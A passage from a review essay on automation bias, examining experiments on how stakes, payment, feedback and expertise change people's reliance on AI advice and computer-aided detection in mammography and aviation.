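The spelling experiments avoid this problem because participants did the real job of correcting a text and could ignore the checker. But in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the whole job was judging the AI's figures, so the results may apply better to people who check AI output for a living than to an analyst who glances at a suggestion while doing something else.

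Lai, Chen and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021). They warn that findings about reliance from low-risk tasks may not apply to high-risk ones, and say it is unclear whether results from online workers apply to judges or doctors. Most of the studies used tasks from areas such as justice and medicine, but few recruited experts. Researchers often picked a task because a dataset was available, and the field has no agreed way to compare tasks.

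Lai and colleagues draw a distinction that is a particular problem for spelling research. In some tasks, people determine the right answer, as when they label what is in a picture. In others, the answer depends on events or biological processes outside human judgement, such as whether a defendant is arrested again. Spelling is the first kind of task, since a competent reader or a dictionary can settle whether an underline is right. An official looking at a risk score has no such check when deciding. The official still has to weigh their own impression against the tool, as Gadala and colleagues describe, but that impression may be very unreliable. In some tasks of this second kind, such as spotting deceptive reviews, people do little better than chance. Ignoring the tool would then be a much more serious mistake than it is with spelling.

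### What might change behaviour at work

Working conditions differ from those in a typical experiment in at least eight ways that could affect reliance. The directions of effect given below are mostly reasoned predictions rather than measured results.

| At work | Acting on alerts | Relying on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Problems are rarer | Less | More |
| Users seldom learn of misses | Little change | More |
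| Users are experts | Less | Unclear |
| Checking takes more effort | More | More |
| Users must answer for mistakes | More | Unclear |
| A colleague may catch misses | Less | More |
| People use the tool for years | Less, if most alerts are false | More |
| Someone else chose the setting | Less | Unclear |

Several of these differences tend to make people ignore alerts and trust silence, but nobody knows how large each effect is, and the effects may influence each other. When problems are rare, silence is nearly always correct, and people will learn this over years of use. But they will also see many false alarms in that time, and in the laboratory false alarms made people rely less on silence as well as on alerts. Feedback matters too, because users notice false alarms far more readily than misses.

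The evidence is mixed on whether expertise protects people from errors caused by a tool. Gadala and colleagues cite studies in which inexperienced users were especially prone to these errors, and others in which experienced users were affected as much or more. Experts can recognise more of a tool's mistakes, but they also have more correct suspicions that they may abandon when the tool flags nothing. Professional status alone does not seem to make people more rational. Kessler and Vesterlund cite a review of 13 comparisons between professionals and students in standard economic games. Only one found that the professionals behaved more as theory predicts. However, those games did not test professionals at their own jobs.

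Experiments directly support the role of effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people find the way out of mazes with the help of a simulated AI. When the AI gave only its answer, people accepted more wrong answers as the mazes became harder. Highlighting the AI's route made its answer easier to check, which reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes but not the easier ones. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced overreliance. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

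Checking a medical scan takes much longer than checking a word, so this account predicts more reliance in the clinic unless the greater benefit of being right makes up for the extra effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their low-stakes game, played by online workers for a short time, may not predict behavior in the clinic. They mention a study in which clinicians had no time to read explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical tests. In their own pilot studies, small changes such as adding a progress bar, naming the AI or telling people which answers were correct affected the results. If details like these matter, the size of an effect in one interface does not reliably predict its size in another.

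Accountability may make people check more carefully, which would reduce reliance of every kind. But people who expect to explain a mistake may also find it easier to defend a decision that agrees with the tool. A doctor who dismisses an alert on what turns out to be a cancer leaves a record of having overruled a correct warning. If the tool missed the cancer too, the doctor can at least point that out. Fear of blame could therefore make doctors follow alerts they doubt without making them search unmarked areas any harder.

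Colleagues can also change how much a user relies on the tool. If a second reader will catch a miss but can't undo a false alarm, the first reader has less reason to act on doubtful alerts and more reason to pass over unmarked items. But colleagues can give advice before the decision, which laboratory participants usually cannot get, according to Levitt and List. A second opinion from someone who has not seen the tool's output would give the user independent evidence and make them less dependent on the tool.

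Staff who use these tools at work do not control the threshold. This differs from the experiments in which people chose it, but not from the spelling experiments, in which the researchers set it. Staff who cannot change an irritating setting may comply less, though the evidence for this, from an experiment by Wiczorek and Zirk, is weak. They also have fewer ways to respond than a writer, who can switch the checker off and read the whole text knowing that nothing else will catch the errors. If a nurse stops paying attention to alerts, the tool stays in use and everyone else assumes it is helping.

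## Experiments that raise the stakes

Researchers can raise the stakes of a task while leaving the rest of it unchanged by paying for accuracy, telling participants a story in which mistakes do serious harm, or simulating danger. If low-stakes experiments are misleading because nothing is at risk, raising the stakes should change how participants use the tools.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for how it should change. A person can either accept an AI's answer without effort or work out their own. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one brings a penalty. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

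AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − cost of effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose the effort of working out an answer alone feels like losing 20p, and a right answer earns £1 while a wrong one loses £1. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone should accept advice from an AI that is right only 70% of the time, because the extra accuracy of working alone isn't worth the effort. If the reward and penalty rise to £10 each, they should accept the advice only if the AI is right at least 79% of the time. Higher stakes should therefore make people less willing to follow a tool that is less accurate than they are. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which larger payments reduced overreliance.

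The formula predicts no such change for people less accurate than the tool, because they should accept its answer whatever the stakes. It also assumes that people know both chances, which they seldom do.

### A bonus for diagnosing imaginary creatures

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tested the effect of stakes with an invented disease. Participants looked at "X-rays" of creatures built from eight blocks and diagnosed the disease if they saw at least two of its symptoms. They first judged 40 images alone, then the same 40 in a different order with advice from an AI, which was correct on 28 of them. After exclusions, 52 people remained.

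| | Low stakes (24 people) | Raised stakes (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus on offer | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy at which nothing was left of it | 60% | 75% |
| The disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment |

Everyone received £4.50 in the end, but participants did not know this while they worked.

Johnson expected the raised-stakes group to be more accurate and to follow wrong advice less often. The group took longer over decisions when they had the AI's advice, but they were no more accurate. On the 12 images that the AI got wrong, they gave the wrong diagnosis more often than the low-stakes group (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect).

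People would have made some of those errors anyway. To measure automation bias more closely, Johnson separately analyzed the images that a participant had diagnosed correctly alone and the AI then got wrong. The median participant kept their correct diagnosis in 42% of these cases at low stakes and 33% at raised stakes (p = .054). The effect size is the same as for the first measure, but this result falls just outside the usual limit for statistical significance, while the first falls just inside it. In groups this small, a few people could have changed either result.

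Both groups gave the task's importance a median rating of five out of five, the highest possible, so it is unclear whether the raised-stakes group felt that more was at risk. Johnson reports a significant difference in decision time, but gives its size as 0.44 standard deviations. In groups of 24 and 28, a difference of that size would normally have a p-value of about .12.

In Johnson's data, spending one standard deviation longer on an image at low stakes was associated with about three times the odds of keeping a correct diagnosis. At raised stakes, extra time made almost no difference to those odds. The estimates suggest that longer deliberation stopped helping when the stakes were raised, but they don't clearly support Johnson's further conclusion that people then deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated.

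The bonus rules make the result more surprising. A participant who followed the AI every time would have got 70% of the images right. If the bonus shrank in proportion to accuracy, that participant would have earned £1 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the raised-stakes group. The people with more money at risk therefore had more reason to look for the AI's mistakes, yet they seem to have followed more of those mistakes.

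Johnson suggests that the creatures were hard to judge, so people under pressure could not confirm their own diagnosis and let the AI decide, perhaps because this spread the responsibility. Under the formula, deferring is reasonable for anyone who doubts they can do better than the AI.

### Paying people to admit ignorance

People can also respond to higher stakes by declining to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this, with 3,132 participants in total. Each participant was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. Participants could leave an answer blank or write "I don't know".

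In the first two experiments, which offered no money for accuracy, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask the AI.

The other three experiments added stakes for half of the participants. Those participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and gained nothing and lost nothing if they declined to answer. Under these rules, declining earns more on average than answering whenever the chance of being right is below one half. In Study 3, participants could request advice and saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically.

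| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 3** | | | |
| No AI, no stakes | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No AI, stakes | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI on request, no stakes | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| AI on request, stakes | 16% | 8% | 76% |
| **Study 4** | | | |
| No AI, no stakes | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| No AI, stakes | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI shown automatically, no stakes | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| AI shown automatically, stakes | 14% | 7% | 79% |

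Stakes made people rely on the AI less. In Study 3, participants with stakes asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those without, and got more answers right. Asking less often cannot fully explain the gain in accuracy, because accuracy rose at least as much in Study 4, where everyone was shown the advice. Stakes probably led people to trust their own memory more often. Participants may also have looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record, but people without AI had the same reason to do so, and stakes did not make them more accurate in either study.

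The improvement was small compared with the harm from the AI. With stakes, the average Study 3 participant's answers to the six questions would have lost them 36 cents if they had AI and 3 cents if they didn't. Answering "I don't know" to all six would have lost them nothing. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they detected no such weakening. In Study 3, stakes raised the share of "I don't know" answers by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it.

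It is uncertain how visible the stakes had to be to affect people's answers. In Study 2, the researchers explained the payments only once, at the start, and "I don't know" answers did not increase significantly, with or without AI. However, participants also rated their confidence after each question, which may have encouraged them to guess.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. The tool was unreliable, but this doesn't show that participants were unreasonable, since they did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would fail. Several leading chatbots often answered the same questions correctly when the researchers tested them, except for one question that they all got wrong. A person who expects an AI to be right most of the time should answer, even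 with 10 cents at risk. In Study 2, people with AI had an average confidence of about 75 out of 100, which would have been about right if the AI had answered three in four questions correctly.

The design also limits what we can conclude from the gain in accuracy. When advice is nearly always wrong, anything that makes people less willing to follow it will make them more accurate. Higher stakes may have helped people recognise bad advice, or only made them warier of all advice. To distinguish between these explanations, an experiment must also include good advice.

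### Puzzles that people can check

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles and could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions determined whether the assistant's answer was right or wrong. The puzzles came from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, which did not vary the stakes, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 15 when its answer was wrong.

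In the third experiment, 450 people did similar puzzles. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other group was not paid for accuracy and got no feedback. The first two rows of the table include only puzzles on which people opened the assistant.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
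| Followed right advice | 88% | 92% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20% | 42% |
| Solved puzzles without AI | 42% | 64% |
| Solved puzzles with right advice available | 69% | 81% |
| Solved puzzles with wrong advice available | 31% | 46% |

People who received pay and feedback followed more good advice and less bad advice, so they had become better at telling the two apart. If they had only become warier of the AI, they would have followed less of both.

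It is unclear how much of this gain was due to stakes. Shaw and Nave always gave pay and feedback together, and feedback alone could have taught people that the assistant made mistakes. Some of the gain had nothing to do with the AI, because pay and feedback also raised the share of puzzles people solved without it by 22 percentage points. Even with pay and feedback, people did worse when wrong advice was available than when they worked alone.

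The best evidence on the effect of money alone comes from an experiment without automated advice. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), offered 1,236 students in Nairobi a bonus for right answers to problems that people often get wrong. Some could win about $1.30, a normal amount for a laboratory, and others about $130, more than the median participant's monthly income. Students offered the larger bonus took 39% longer, but they did significantly better only on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, where right answers rose from 38% to 48%.

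One of the problems on which students did no better with the large bonus matters to anyone who uses an alerting tool. In it, 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and an X-ray is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. Students had to estimate how likely a woman with a positive X-ray is to have cancer. The answer is about 8%, but most people give a much higher figure because they neglect the low prevalence. On this and a similar problem about car accidents, about 11% of the students were roughly right with the small bonus and 8% with the large one, a difference that could easily be chance.

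Presenting the same information differently seemed to help more. When the problems used counts, such as 8 out of every 10 women, and included a diagram, 26% of answers were roughly right, compared with 11% for versions with percentages. The large bonus may also have helped a little with the counts, but the difference was not significant. To help staff understand what an alert means, a hospital might therefore do better to change how it presents the tool's record than to remind them how much is at stake.

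Enke and colleagues conclude that money makes people try harder, but that many errors come from not knowing how to approach a problem. Extra effort helps with the bat-and-ball problem because anyone who adds the two prices will see that the first answer is wrong. It helps less when people don't recognise their mistake even after a second look. The conclusion surprised specialists. Before seeing the results, 68 researchers and students familiar with experimental economics had predicted that the large bonus would improve performance by about 25% over the small one.

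### Simulated danger

Some researchers have tried to make mistakes feel risky without relying on money. The easiest way is to use a cover story. In a 2010 experiment by Perkins and others, people planned routes with an automated aid and relied on it less when the story described more dangerous driving hazards. Lyons and Stokes seemed to find the opposite in 2012. When an attack was more likely in their military navigation task, participants relied more on an automated tool than on a human adviser. But the adviser gave no reasons and, in the high-risk condition, always recommended a route that went against the record of past attacks, so participants may have been avoiding bad advice.

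Another method is to threaten people with a longer session. In 2017, Chancey and others told some participants that they would have to stay longer without extra pay if they did badly. Trust in the tool helped to explain how far participants complied with it, but only among those who had received this warning. A plausible reason is that when errors have no consequences, people follow a tool they distrust just to get through the task. If so, low-stakes experiments may underestimate how much trust matters at work. But in 2020, Sato and others told some participants that they might have to repeat the experiment, and found no overall difference in their performance, attention or trust.

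Virtual reality can create a more convincing danger. In one experiment, 65 people wore headsets and played technicians who had to cross a ramp either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. They first had to work out which atmospheric condition threatened the ramp. If they chose the wrong protection against it, the ramp cracked, and anyone who did not quickly turn back fell. One group had an aid that narrowed down the possible conditions, so they had to check instrument readings to find the answer, while the other group's aid named the condition. The researchers told everyone to verify what the aid indicated.

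People whose aid gave the full answer checked fewer of the relevant readings than the other group. The greater danger at 70 metres made them check more than they did at half a metre, but still less than the others did. Height had no overall effect on how much people said they trusted their aid.

This supports the idea that higher stakes make people check more, but it cannot show that they catch more errors, because neither aid made any. The researchers also excluded the three most reliant participants, who never checked anything. The effect of danger may also fade. Participants found the high ramp less frightening by the end of the session, even though a fall was still possible. Someone who makes serious decisions every day for years may also get used to the risk.

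### Paying people to think for themselves

An employer who worries about overreliance could reward independent work directly. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or solve the picture themselves. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80 for accuracy, so the groups differed in what earned money rather than in how much was at stake.

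| | Standard pay | Bonus for any picture | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay for a right answer after choosing to solve | None | 3p | 6p |
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but accuracy hardly changed. One reason is that some people chose to solve a picture themselves but entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Such answers were more common when the bonus applied to every picture (45%) than with standard pay (17%). Some of these people may have reached the same answer on their own, but several wrote that they had copied the AI for the money.

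With the targeted bonus, accuracy was 57% on pictures where people usually outperform the AI, compared with 50% with standard pay. The bonus also led people to accept the AI's answer less often on pictures where the AI was more accurate. Holstein and colleagues report all these differences as highly significant, but the differences in overall accuracy are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, differences that small would ordinarily be indistinguishable from chance, so the very low p-values probably depend on how the researchers weighted their data. The fall in acceptance is too large for the weighting to matter.

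A hospital could easily make the same mistake with its own statistics. If it rewarded doctors for overruling a tool, or just counted how often they did, they would overrule it more often whether or not their decisions improved.

### Why the results differ

Higher stakes reduced dependence on the AI in the film questions and the mazes, but may have increased it with the imaginary creatures. Whether people could choose to see the advice probably doesn't explain the difference. Johnson showed the AI's advice on every image, but Marcoccia and colleagues also always showed it in Study 4, and higher stakes still made people follow wrong advice less.

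Participants' ability to check the answers explains more. In the mazes and the bat-and-ball puzzles, someone who tries harder can find out whether an answer is right. With the creatures, a participant could look for longer and still not know whether a bone was abnormal. The film questions fit this explanation less well, because someone who doesn't remember the colour of a turtle can't work it out. But people who remembered the film could rely on their memory, and those who didn't could decline to answer. Johnson's participants had to choose one of two diagnoses, so anyone who was unsure could only guess or follow the AI.

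The quality of the advice matters too. Johnson's AI was right 70% of the time, so a worried participant had some reason to rely on it. The practice round included the correct diagnoses, so people could see roughly how accurate the AI was. In the film experiments, by contrast, people who moved away from the AI's advice nearly always benefited from doing so.

The payment rules may also have affected the result. In the film and puzzle experiments, each answer earned or lost a fixed amount. Johnson based the bonus on accuracy over the whole task and acknowledges that this may have weakened the link between stakes and individual decisions. The rules could even have reversed the intended difference in stakes for some participants. The raised-stakes group had to get more than 75% right to keep any of the bonus, so one more right answer was worth nothing to someone with an accuracy between 60% and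 75%. In the low-stakes group, it was worth 25p at the same accuracy if the bonus shrank in equal steps. Few participants are likely to have worked this out, but some may have felt that they couldn't reach the target.

These explanations came after the results, and no experiment has tested them against each other. To do so, a fairly simple experiment could use the same creatures and the same AI, pay a fixed amount for each right diagnosis, and make the symptoms easy to check in half of the images. If the ability to check is what matters, higher pay should reduce overreliance on the AI for the easy images, and either barely change it or increase it for the hard ones.

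### What a bonus cannot imitate

When a study offers a bonus, participants who make errors lose money themselves, whereas in medicine or policing most of the harm falls on someone else. Johnson tried to suggest harm to others by calling the disease life-threatening, but participants could see that the patients were made of blocks. The students in Nairobi really could win a month's income, but missing out on it is a different kind of loss from a stranger's missed cancer. It is not obvious which affects behaviour more, and researchers cannot ethically put strangers at risk to find out.

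In the formula from Holstein and colleagues, what matters is the reward and penalty to the person deciding. A salaried doctor may earn the same whether or not they catch the tool's mistake, and a heavy caseload leaves little time for checking. In financial terms, a decision that could kill a patient may therefore have lower stakes for the doctor than a film question has for a volunteer who can lose 10 cents. The researchers name medical diagnosis and legal review among the fields where they expect the problem to be serious.

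The prediction leaves out professional duty. Most doctors would feel terrible about missing a cancer, whatever they were paid, and the formula should include that feeling in the penalty. But nobody has measured how strong it is compared with fatigue at the end of a long shift, and a bonus cannot replace it. Paying people may even lead them to think differently, as it did for those who copied the AI's answers to collect their 3p.

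Blame is easier to study, since an experimenter can require people to justify their decisions. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to accept wrong recommendations from an automated aid. Johnson suspects that people under pressure defer to an AI partly because doing so spreads the responsibility. Both could be true, since the effect of blame may depend on whether people must answer for their accuracy or for departing from the tool. Online participants who can lose only a bonus usually don't have to answer for either.

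People also tend to have less time for serious decisions. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds for each puzzle, without changing the pay. When people had opened the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it about as often with the time limit (72%) as without it (75%). But with the limit they solved fewer puzzles on their own, 33% instead of 47%. In an emergency, people have a reason to check a suggestion but less time to do it, and none of these experiments varied the stakes and the time limit together.

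In all the experiments that paid for right answers, every wrong answer cost participants the same amount, whereas in a cancer clinic one kind of error is usually much worse than the other. Experiments with larger bonuses can test whether people try harder, but not whether they would move their cutoff far enough to allow for that difference.

These payment experiments also reveal little about how people act when a tool makes no suggestion. Their tools answered every question, or every question on which someone asked for an answer. Whether higher stakes would make a reader search an X-ray more carefully when the tool has marked nothing on it is a separate question, because the reader has no advice to doubt.

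## Professionals tested on real cases

Breast screening is the professional task most like the spelling experiments. *Computer-aided detection* software marks areas of an X-ray that might show cancer, much as a spelling checker underlines words, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Researchers can test readers on old X-rays for which a biopsy or a later clear screening has already established whether the woman had cancer.

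In a British trial of one such product, ImageChecker, 50 readers judged 180 old cases, 60 of them cancers, once with the software and once without. On average, the software did not significantly change the share of cancers or of healthy women that they recalled. But opposite effects can cancel out in an average, and the software missed too few of the cancers for the trial to show how readers reacted to its failures.

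### Cancers without a mark

For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked only 10 of the cancers correctly. It had marked only the wrong places in 11 and nothing in the other nine. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial judged the cases with the software's marks, and they recalled only 52% of the cancers. That was so few that the researchers gave the same X-rays, without marks, to 19 other readers to find out whether the cases were unusually hard.

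| Share of cases recalled | 20 readers with the software | 19 readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a correct mark (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks (12) | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy cases with no marks (18) | 6% | 12% |

Readers with the software recalled less than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. The cases were hard. Six senior readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was, and their answers suggested that six of the 30 were probably invisible on X-ray. With those six excluded, readers with the software still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers, 33% compared with 54% for readers without it.

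The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second half of the study only after seeing the results of the first. They considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, although 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The table gives some reason to doubt that the groups were equivalent, because readers with the software recalled fewer cases of every kind, including correctly marked cancers, where the mark should, if anything, have made them more likely to recall.

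For four of the five kinds of case, the odds that a reader would recall the woman were between 1.7 and 2.1 times lower in the group with the software. Those four differences could arise simply because readers in that group were more reluctant to recall anyone. For cancers the software did not mark, the odds were 3.2 times lower, and only this extra drop is specific evidence that the missing marks influenced readers. The missing marks may therefore have had a real effect, but one much smaller than the gap between 46% and 21% suggests.

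A study by Stephen Taplin and others supports the idea that software affects doctors' decisions even when it marks nothing. Patient Care Online reports that the study used 341 mammograms, and that doctors were less likely to recommend further tests when the software left a visible lesion unmarked than when they worked without the software. Because the lesions were visible, hidden cancers can't explain the result.

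### What the readers had learned to expect

The readers in Alberdi's first group had good reason to trust an unmarked X-ray. In each of the three sets they had seen in the trial, the software had left only one or two cancers completely unmarked, along with 6 to 11 healthy cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The researchers did not tell the readers about the change and tried to make the new set look like the old ones. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a tool gets worse without anyone telling its users, which differs somewhat from the harm done by a tool whose performance is steady.

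Ten of the 20 readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four of the ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although it had missed about twice the usual share. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones. The Pittsburgh researchers had argued, without testing it, that writers see a checker's false alarms but not its misses. These radiologists and radiographers, working in their own field, judged the software partly by how few distracting marks it made.

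As with the Pittsburgh writers, readers may have either searched less or dismissed their own doubts when the software marked nothing. Alberdi and colleagues could not rule out either explanation, but there is slight evidence for the second in the original trial. When readers had been unsure about a healthy case without the software, they tended to move closer to "no recall" with it. The researchers found no such shift for cancers. They suspect that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance, and in these healthy cases it led to better decisions.

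The makers of the software designed it to point out things a reader might overlook, and left it to the reader to judge whether a visible spot was dangerous. Readers misuse it if they assume a spot they have already found is harmless because the software didn't flag it.

### Did the best readers lose the most?

In the Pittsburgh study, errors that Word did not mark hurt the stronger writers' performance most. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for a similar pattern in the data from the British trial.

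They first gave each cancer a difficulty score, the share of the 50 readers who missed it without the software. Then they scored how well each reader told cancers from healthy cases, also without the software, by subtracting the share of healthy cases the reader recalled from the share of cancers the reader recalled, so a reader who recalled 80% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy cases would score 0.6. The readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

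Next, the researchers fitted two equations, one for reading with the software and one for reading without it, to estimate how likely a reader of a given ability was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty. They chose the terms stepwise, adding one only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Subtracting one estimate from the other showed where the software seemed to help and where it seemed to do harm. The researchers used these differences to divide the readers at a score of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of one half, then checked the pattern against the raw decisions.

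| Share of cancers found | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| The 44 less discriminating readers, without the software | 90% | 29% |
| The 6 most discriminating readers, without the software | 92% | 40% |
| The software alone | 82% | 27% |

With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, or roughly 32 more cancers recalled in almost 2,000 readings. The six most discriminating readers found 14.5 points fewer of the harder cancers, or about 13 fewer recalled in 89 readings. The small gain across many readers could largely offset the large loss among a few, which would explain why the trial found no average effect.

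The loss resembles the Pittsburgh result, but the evidence for it is weaker. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines after seeing where the harm appeared. The confidence interval for the loss, from 3 to 26 points, does not account for this choice, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers who ran the trial had looked for a difference between more and less able readers and found no evidence of one.

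Luck could also explain the drop, because the six readers were classed as the best based on the same unaided readings that the comparison used as its baseline. Anyone who scores unusually well once will probably do somewhat worse the next time, with or without a computer. The six found 40% of the harder cancers without the software and about 26% with it, while the other readers found 29% without it. If the six had merely been lucky without the software, we would expect their rate to fall to around 29%, and 89 readings are too few to distinguish 26% from 29%.

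The researchers rejected this possibility because readers' ability scores were not significantly related to the share of cancers they found without the software. But the p-value was .08, and a reader who happens to find many hard cancers gets a higher ability score by definition. The spelling experiment by Gadala and colleagues has a similar flaw. The Pittsburgh experiment provides stronger evidence on this point because it avoids the problem. Testing readers on one set of X-rays and measuring the software's effect on another would settle the question.

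The data also do not confirm the usual explanation for the loss, which is that the best readers were misled when the software failed to mark a cancer. If that were so, the loss should appear in the cancers that the software had not marked correctly. Povyakalo and colleagues analysed those 15 cancers separately and found no statistically significant loss among the six readers, although six readers and 15 cancers are too few to rule one out.

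The same data show more clearly that the software tended to fail where people failed. It found 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones. Calculations that assume a tool and its user err independently would make this combination look much safer than it was.

### Changing the software's accuracy

*Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001) varied how the software behaved, which neither the trial nor its reanalysis did. Seven radiologists each read 120 cases under five conditions. One condition had no marks. In the other four, the software marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and placed an average of either 0.5 or 2 false marks on each image.

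The seven radiologists did better with the software than without it when it marked 90% of abnormalities and made few false marks. Their performance declined as the software became less accurate. When its sensitivity and specificity fell, they also missed more abnormalities in areas it had not marked. All of them showed the same trends.

This experiment comes closest to the spelling study with two settings, but only one pair of conditions resembles a choice of threshold. In one condition the tool marked 90% of abnormalities and made 2 false marks per image, and in the other it marked 50% and made 0.5 false marks per image. The other comparisons were between a better tool and a worse one, and the better one unsurprisingly helped more.

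The tool's false marks had more effect on how well radiologists found masses, while its missing marks had more effect on how well they found clusters of calcium specks, another sign of cancer. If this holds, the best threshold could depend on which sign a reader is looking for, even for the same reader. In the spelling experiment, the better setting also seemed to change with the difficulty of the text.

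The results for unmarked areas agree less well with the laboratory findings. When false alarms were frequent, students watching a gauge checked it more often while the aid gave no alarm. If radiologists had done the same, they should have missed fewer abnormalities in unmarked areas as false marks became more common, unless the software's lower sensitivity outweighed the benefit. A plausible reason for the difference is that checking an X-ray takes more work than glancing at a gauge. Radiologists have to search the image, and dismissing false marks leaves them less time for the rest of it.

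The spelling and X-ray results match even less well on false alarms, where the tool marks something that has nothing wrong with it. In Pittsburgh, Word's wrong underlines led both stronger and weaker writers to spoil correct text. In Alberdi's study, readers with the software recalled 8% of the healthy women whose X-rays it had marked, while readers without it recalled 13%. ImageChecker placed about two marks on every case in an earlier evaluation, so its users knew that nearly all marks meant nothing. Writers had not seen their checker be wrong so often, and its false underlines came with a suggested correction. The spelling studies therefore seem a better guide to what professionals miss when a tool fails to mark a problem than to how they respond to false alarms.

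### Students and pilots

One group of researchers studying automation bias in flying tested both students and professionals. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events. Half of them had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

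The students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Exaggerated trust does not explain this well, because the students estimated the aid's reliability at only about 82% when it was actually about 94%. They also reported as much effort as the students who worked alone. People can apparently rely on a tool even when they underestimate its reliability, perhaps because looking at the gauges takes attention away from the joystick.

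Despite these errors, the students with the aid did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the advantage would have disappeared once it failed on about one event in five. Alberdi's readers worked with software that failed on two cancers in three, so their results, like those from the Pittsburgh letter, can't show whether the tool is worth having.

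Professional pilots make the same two kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. This finding is a correlation, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. The finding still agrees with the student research, in which an experimenter imposed the accountability.

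When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots to explain their decisions, the pilots also sometimes "remembered" expected cues that had never appeared. A pilot who acts on a false warning may sincerely report having seen evidence that confirmed it. It is therefore risky to rely on what professionals say after an incident about whether they checked the tool.

The group then ran parallel studies of students and professional pilots, working alone or in crews of two. In both studies, people still made these errors when working with a second person or when told to verify the automation. Training students about automation bias did reduce some of their errors. A second person watching the same aid is evidently not an independent check on it, which matters wherever two radiologists see the same computer marks.

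Pilots therefore make the same kinds of errors as students, but possibly at a different rate. The pilots' performance depended partly on how important an event was, so a student's missing four in ten unannounced gauge readings is weak evidence of how often airline crews would overlook a failing engine.

### Pathologists and a working AI

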